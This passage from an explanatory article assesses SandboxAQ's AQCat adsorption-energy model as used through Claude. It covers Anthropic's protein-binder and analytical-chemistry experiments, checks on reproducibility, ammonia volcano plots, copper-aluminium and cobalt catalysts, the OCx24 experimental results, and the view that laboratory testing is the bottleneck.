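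The most impressive evidence that Claude can direct specialist models comes from biology. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published the day before AQCat's general release, describes a campaign to design small proteins that bind to 15 target proteins. Working in Claude Science, Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available design and structure-prediction models, and picked which designs to test. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

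Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. When each model worked on many targets at once, the hit rate was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it took one target at a time. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to 15%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked, and only Opus 4.8, the less capable model overall, succeeded against TNFα, an important drug target. Anthropic says it doesn't know why.

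Anthropic gave Claude far more guidance than a novice would, in a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the prompt as the working knowledge of a design campaign written into one protocol. Claude also had up to 12,500 hours on high-end GPUs for each multi-target run. After that, people did little beyond approving access requests and keeping the computers running.

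Anthropic's second experiment gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files and a much shorter prompt asking it to process them. Claude measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. In a follow-up measurement, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. It could do this because it had the raw data. With AQCat, Claude receives a final energy value and has much less to check.

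Both experiments show that Claude can carry out long scientific tasks with specialist software, but neither provides evidence of how accurately AQCat predicts adsorption energies or how well Claude chooses catalyst surfaces.

### Students and experimenters

An interface that needs no code helps experimental chemists who know what a facet is but have never built a slab in Python. They can ask for the adsorption energy of carbon monoxide on three copper alloys before deciding which to make, and would probably recognize an absurd answer. Students can learn a good deal by changing the facet and seeing how the energy changes.

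The risk is greater for someone who can't judge the answer, because a wrong facet or an unsuitable reference produces no error message. SandboxAQ's drug-discovery model, AQPotency, returns an uncertainty estimate and shows whether the protein was in its training data. SandboxAQ describes nothing similar for AQCat. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, SandboxAQ answers "How accurate are the results?" only for AQPotency.

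The catalysis studies don show how often novices would make mistakes, because specialists wrote the instructions in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are also much less capable than today's best models, which probably make fewer mistakes about strong and weak binding. Even a better model can't identify the intended reaction without prompting the user for it. It helps to have Claude state the material, facet, adsorbate and reference, and explain what "best" means, before it runs anything. This takes little time and gives a supervisor something to check.

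### Checking and repeating the calculation

Claude Science helps with part of this by recording code, messages and, according to Anthropic, the software environment behind each figure. A user can check the parameters Claude sent against the original question, and the energies in a chart against those AQCat returned. The app's reviewing agent may also catch an energy that Claude supplied from memory, since that number has no traceable source.

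The record contains much less information about the calculation on SandboxAQ's servers, and the chemist can't see which version of the model produced a result. Rerunning the saved code redraws a chart from the stored energies, but recalculating them requires a new request to SandboxAQ. If the new energy differs from the old one, the cause could be an updated model or a different set of placements, and the chemist may have no way to tell which.

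Running the same well-known surface at the start of every project would at least reveal such a change, and each run would cost a dollar. For a stronger check, a researcher can run the downloadable AQCat25-EV2 model on the same surface, although agreement would show only that the two models match. SandboxAQ's dataset page includes a script that searches the DFT results by adsorbate, element and facet. Entries from the validation sets are a fairer test because the model did not train on them directly. If the search finds nothing for an unusual alloy, the researcher needs a new DFT calculation.

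## Laboratory results for catalysts chosen by calculation

A DFT calculation can confirm an adsorption energy from AQCat, but only an experiment can show whether the surface is a good catalyst. The success rate of computational screening is hard to estimate because research groups seldom publish the candidates that failed. Abed, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* that there were only a few examples of screening leading to catalysts that performed well in the laboratory.

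### The volcano plot for ammonia

In a volcano plot for ammonia synthesis, the horizontal axis shows how strongly each metal binds nitrogen, and the vertical axis shows how fast it makes ammonia, on a logarithmic scale. Molybdenum is on the strong-binding side, cobalt and nickel are on the weak-binding side, and iron and ruthenium are near the top. Industry uses iron, which is far cheaper than ruthenium.

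A simple model reproduces this shape. Let ΔE be the energy change when a nitrogen molecule splits into two atoms attached to the surface. Splitting needs two free sites, so the rate depends on the barrier E_a and on the square of θ, the fraction of sites that are free:

rate ∝ exp(−E_a / kT) × θ²

The barrier follows the straight line E_a ≈ αΔE + β. In *The Brønsted-Evans-Polanyi Relation and the Volcano Plot for Ammonia Synthesis*, Logadottir, Rod and colleagues used DFT to show that this holds for nitrogen on a range of metals.

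On a weak-binding metal, nearly every site is free, so θ is close to 1 and the rate depends on binding only through the barrier. It varies as exp(−αΔE / kT), which falls as binding gets weaker. On a strong-binding metal, nitrogen atoms cover almost the whole surface and θ² varies as exp(ΔE / kT). Multiplying this by the barrier factor gives exp((1 − α)ΔE / kT), which rises as binding gets weaker. The rate therefore peaks at an intermediate binding strength, where the two trends meet.

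The rate can fall much faster on one side of the peak than on the other. With an illustrative α of 0.8 at 700 K, a metal whose ΔE is 0.3 eV too weak is about 50 times slower than one at the peak, while a metal whose ΔE is 0.3 eV too strong is only about three times slower. Because ΔE includes two nitrogen atoms, any error in AQCat's energy for a single atom is doubled.

The best-known success of this approach is the cobalt–molybdenum catalyst. Jacobsen, Dahl and colleagues (2001), in *Catalyst Design by Interpolation in the Periodic Table*, presented it as a way to reach peak activity by combining a metal from each side of the peak. But almost 11 months before the journal received that paper, Jacobsen (2000), in *Novel class of ammonia synthesis catalysts*, had reported that the nitride Co₃Mo₃N, with some caesium added, was more active than the commercial iron catalyst. The idea may have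 guided the earlier experiments, but going by the published dates, the interpolation explained a catalyst that Jacobsen had already made.

The explanation may also be incomplete. Calculations in *A comparative analysis of the mechanisms of ammonia synthesis on various catalysts* suggest that on Co₃Mo₃N, the nitrogen molecule attaches where a nitrogen atom is missing from the surface, and hydrogen reacts with it before the two nitrogen atoms separate. The volcano model assumes they separate first. If the calculations are right, it was partly luck that the volcano plot led to a good catalyst.

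### Promoted cobalt and magnetism

A volcano plot can rule out a good catalyst. A screen for ammonia synthesis based on nitrogen binding to clean cobalt would have discarded the metal, but adding barium increases cobalt's activity more than a hundredfold, as Hagen, Barfod and colleagues (2003) found in *Ammonia synthesis with barium-promoted iron–cobalt alloys supported on carbon*. Among the barium-promoted iron–cobalt catalysts they tested, those with cobalt and no iron were by far the most active.

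Barium is a promoter, an additive that makes a catalyst more active. On a non-magnetic metal such as ruthenium, a promoter mainly works by giving electrons to the surface, which creates an electric field that lowers the barrier to splitting nitrogen. According to *A spin promotion effect in catalytic ammonia synthesis*, lithium, barium, calcium and lanthanum also reduce the magnetism of the cobalt atoms next to them, which lowers the barrier further.

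In *Spin-mediated promotion of Co catalysts for ammonia synthesis* (2024), Ke Zhang, Ang Cao and colleagues tested whether lanthanum makes cobalt a better catalyst. They evaporated lanthanum onto cobalt crystals with stepped surfaces, and separately put cobalt nanoparticles on lanthanum nitride films. The ammonia formed at the steps, where the lanthanum had settled, as Cao's calculations had predicted. At 350 °C and atmospheric pressure, each active site completed about one reaction every two seconds, more than on any other model catalyst they tested under those conditions. Physics Today's *Creating a good ammonia catalyst from an unreactive metal* (2024) reports that the catalyst was twice as active as iron.

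This is good evidence for SandboxAQ's argument that magnetism matters. A DFT calculation without spin treats cobalt as nonmagnetic, so it can't capture the lanthanum's effect of reducing cobalt's magnetism. But the hosted AQCat tool would probably miss this catalyst too, because its request has no field for a promoter atom at a step. It might find a crystal that contains both cobalt and lanthanum, but that is a different surface. A researcher could build the correct surface and run it through the downloaded model, but would need to check the result with DFT because such structures are unlike most of the training data.

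Researchers at Westlake University in China report that cobalt and nickel were 100 to 10,000 times more active in their paramagnetic form, in which the atomic spins no longer line up, than in their ferromagnetic form. Nickel loses its ferromagnetism at about 355 °C, below the usual temperature of an ammonia plant. AQCat25's calculations represent surfaces at absolute zero, so even an accurate AQCat energy for nickel may be for the wrong magnetic state.

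### Copper and aluminium for making ethylene

In *Accelerated discovery of CO2 electrocatalysts using active machine learning* (2020), Zhong, Tran and colleagues describe a copper–aluminium catalyst that is a clearer case of computation coming first. They wanted to use electricity to turn carbon dioxide into ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Copper was the standard catalyst. An earlier volcano plot suggested that the best surfaces would bind carbon monoxide, an intermediate in the reaction, at about −0.67 eV.

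Zhong and colleagues started with 244 copper-containing crystals, which gave them 12,229 surfaces and 228,969 possible binding sites. They ran DFT on a few sites, trained a machine-learning model on the results, used it to pick sites likely to have binding energies near −0.67 eV, and ran DFT on those. They repeated this cycle, running about 4,000 DFT simulations in total, fewer than 2% of the number of sites. Copper–aluminium had the most sites near the target energy and the greatest variety of them.

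They then made several versions and measured the Faradaic efficiency, the share of the electric current that goes into making a given product:

| Electrode, at 600 mA/cm² | Current going into ethylene |
|---|---|
| Pure copper | 35% |
| Porous copper with 2–3% aluminium at the surface | 53% |
| Aluminium implanted in or deposited on copper | About 60% |
| Porous copper–aluminium, about 10% aluminium at the surface | 80% at best, 75% on average over 17 samples |

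The porous copper control suggests that much of the improvement over pure copper came from the porous structure, which the screen did not include, though the trace of aluminium may have helped. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. At 400 mA/cm², the alloy reached just over 80% and pure copper about 66%, a much smaller gap than between 80% and 35%.

The alloy ran for over 100 hours in the best test. That is encouraging for a laboratory electrode, but industrial electrodes have to last for years.

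Edward Sargent, one of the project's leaders, says in the University of Toronto's *Artificial intelligence helps researchers produce record-setting catalyst* (2020) that the first experiments didn't work. The team persisted because the calculations predicted that almost any arrangement of copper and aluminium would help. Without that prediction, the researchers might have moved on to another material. The paper reports laboratory tests of only this alloy, so it can't show how many of the screen's other candidates would have worked.

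### The OCx24 experiments

OCx24 was a much broader test, run by researchers at Meta, the University of Toronto, Carnegie Mellon University and the equipment maker VSParticle. Brook Wander, one of its lead authors, later co-wrote the AQCat25 preprint. The team made 572 samples from 13 elements, some with a robot that mixed metal salts and others by vaporizing metal rods with sparks. They tested 441 electrodes, first for making hydrogen from water and then for reducing carbon dioxide at five currents. After they merged near-identical compositions, 179 materials remained for analysis.

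Abed and colleagues calculated the adsorption energies of six adsorbates on 19,406 materials, using a machine-learned potential followed by DFT. They fitted models to predict the experimental results from these energies. To test a model on a new combination of elements, they left every sample with that combination out of the fitting.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. In the carbon dioxide column, the measurement is the amount of hydrogen produced as a by-product.

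| Information given to the model | Making hydrogen | Reducing carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Adsorption energies | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Properties of the elements, such as atomic radius | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.21 |

For hydrogen, adsorption energies were a useful guide, but simple properties of the elements were almost as useful. When the researchers applied the models to all 19,406 materials, the one based on adsorption energies placed platinum, the best-known hydrogen catalyst, at the peak of the volcano plot, although no sample had contained platinum. The model based on element properties ranked about half of the materials above platinum. Adsorption energies therefore seem most valuable for materials unlike those a laboratory has already tested.

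The calculations were almost no help with carbon dioxide. Even the model with both kinds of information had an R² of zero when predicting how much carbon monoxide new combinations of elements would produce. The adsorption energies had been checked with DFT, so errors in the machine-learned potential are unlikely to explain this result.

The choice of facet mattered too. A real catalyst particle exposes many facets, and for hydrogen, a plain average over all of them gave the best results. Giving more weight to the facets expected to be common worked less well, and using a single tightly packed facet brought no improvement. Abed and colleagues included every facet with Miller indices up to two. A simple cubic metal has six of these, so averaging the energies of two adsorbates over them on AQCat would cost $12 per material, instead of $2 for a single facet.

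Both the copper–aluminium work and OCx24 predate AQCat. Newer projects are trying other approaches. In April 2026 ARPA-E (2026), a US government agency that funds energy research, described an award of almost $3 million to the University of Rochester to find catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into methanol and ethanol. The project would use language models to represent catalysts through the text of their synthesis procedures and reaction conditions. This would take in information that an adsorption energy leaves out, but so far the project is only a plan.

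### What adsorption energy leaves out

An adsorption energy gives only an indirect estimate of a reaction barrier. Logadottir and colleagues found that the linear relation between the two depends on the structure of the site, so a step and a flat surface can bind nitrogen equally strongly and still have different barriers. The slowest part of the reaction may also be the release of the finished ammonia. The review *Ammonia Synthesis over Transition Metal Catalysts* reports this for some tantalum and manganese nitrides, which bind ammonia by 2.3 to 2.9 eV. A screen for nitrogen binding alone would miss this, but a chemist could detect it by also running ammonia as an adsorbate.

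Working catalyst surfaces are also crowded with molecules, which usually repel each other and so bind more weakly, and which may block the best sites. AQCat instead calculates the energy of an adsorbate on an otherwise clean slab. Abed and colleagues concluded that such energies, even combined with element properties, were not enough to predict how catalysts reduce carbon dioxide.

In an electrochemical cell, the catalyst surface is in contact with a liquid and has a voltage applied to it. The voltage, the liquid, its acidity and its dissolved salts can all stabilize some intermediates more than others. Green hydrogen, one of the uses SandboxAQ advertises, is normally made in such cells. The OCx24 results suggest that simple adsorption energies can still work reasonably well there, at least for the half of the reaction that makes the hydrogen.

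A catalyst must also survive reaction conditions, so Abed and colleagues first removed materials that calculations predicted would decompose. Ammonia catalysts have a different problem, because promoters such as barium react readily with oxygen and remain oxides unless the gas is extremely dry.

Abed and colleagues called synthesis their biggest challenge. Only 43 of their 179 materials closely matched a single crystal structure from the databases. The rest were mixtures or uncertain matches, so even a perfectly accurate adsorption energy might have been calculated for a crystal that wasn't in the reactor.

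Cobalt costs more than iron, and lanthanum costs more than the potassium oxide that ammonia plants use as a promoter. Because of these costs, the researchers don't expect their catalyst to replace iron soon, according to Physics Today.

SandboxAQ lists two further models as "coming soon". AQCat26 Spin Fast is meant to run complete transition-state calculations quickly enough for a language model to wait for the result. If it is accurate, it would directly provide the missing energy barriers. AQCat26 Dispersion is for large molecules and would let AQCat handle more kinds of reactions. This matters for aviation fuel and plastics recycling, which both involve long carbon chains.

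Neither description mentions crowding, liquids, voltage, stability, synthesis or cost. SandboxAQ seems to want to model more than single energies. *Principal Product Manager, Chemical Simulation* (2026), a job advertisement from November, lists moving the company's products towards "reaction-level modeling" among the duties. The company also asks for experience that includes microkinetic modelling, which combines the barriers and surface coverages of many steps into an overall rate.

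### Has a laboratory tested a catalyst found with AQCat?

SandboxAQ does not mention any laboratory results for catalysts chosen with AQCat in its August release, on its product page or in the October 2025 release that launched the models. In October it quoted Bob Maughon, a former chief technology officer of the chemical company SABIC, who said the model was "opening the door to novel catalysts", but he did not name any catalyst found with it.

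The lack of published laboratory results is weak evidence against the model. Researchers have had the trained models for just over a year, and making and testing a new catalyst can easily take longer. A company that found a good one might also keep it secret. But without such results, SandboxAQ's public case rests on agreement with DFT. A convincing test would be to publish a ranked list, make some materials from the top and some from the middle, and have a laboratory measure them without knowing their ranks.

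### Testing as the bottleneck

SandboxAQ's sales argument also depends on how slowly laboratories work. In the October release, SandboxAQ (2025) said that mostly laboratory-based methods "typically process fewer than 100 catalysts per week". It repeated the figure in August and on its product page, but gave no source in any of the three places.

As a rough check, OCx24's test took 54 minutes per electrode, so one test station running 40 hours a week could test about 44. Making the samples was slower, because printing one with the spark method took a few hours, not counting heat treatment. The two to 30 candidates a week in the company's October 2025 blog post therefore seem realistic for a group with one set of equipment, and a laboratory with several sets could exceed 100. SandboxAQ's figure is plausible as a ceiling for ordinary laboratories, but it is not a measurement.

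If testing is this slow, faster screening may only lengthen the queue of untested catalysts. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter said physical experiments or data collection held them back, and that the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

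The survey wasn't specific to catalysis, and it relied on scientists' own impressions. Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, so they may have reached too many frequent AI users. They also didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Still, the finding fits what OCx24 shows about the work of making and testing alloys. Automation could ease the problem. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that chemistry has some of the few experiments that laboratories can automate so far, but that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

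When a laboratory can test only a fixed number of materials, the quality of the ranking matters more than its length. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alloys are excellent and the laboratory can test 50. Choosing at random would find one of the 20 on average. Testing the 50 highest-ranked alloys would find about 12 if the predictions were as good as those for hydrogen in OCx24 (R² of 0.59), but two or three if they were only as good as those for carbon dioxide (R² of 0.05). Both estimates assume that predictions and results follow bell curves. They may be optimistic for a new AQCat user, because Abed and colleagues fitted their models to laboratory results that the user would not yet have.
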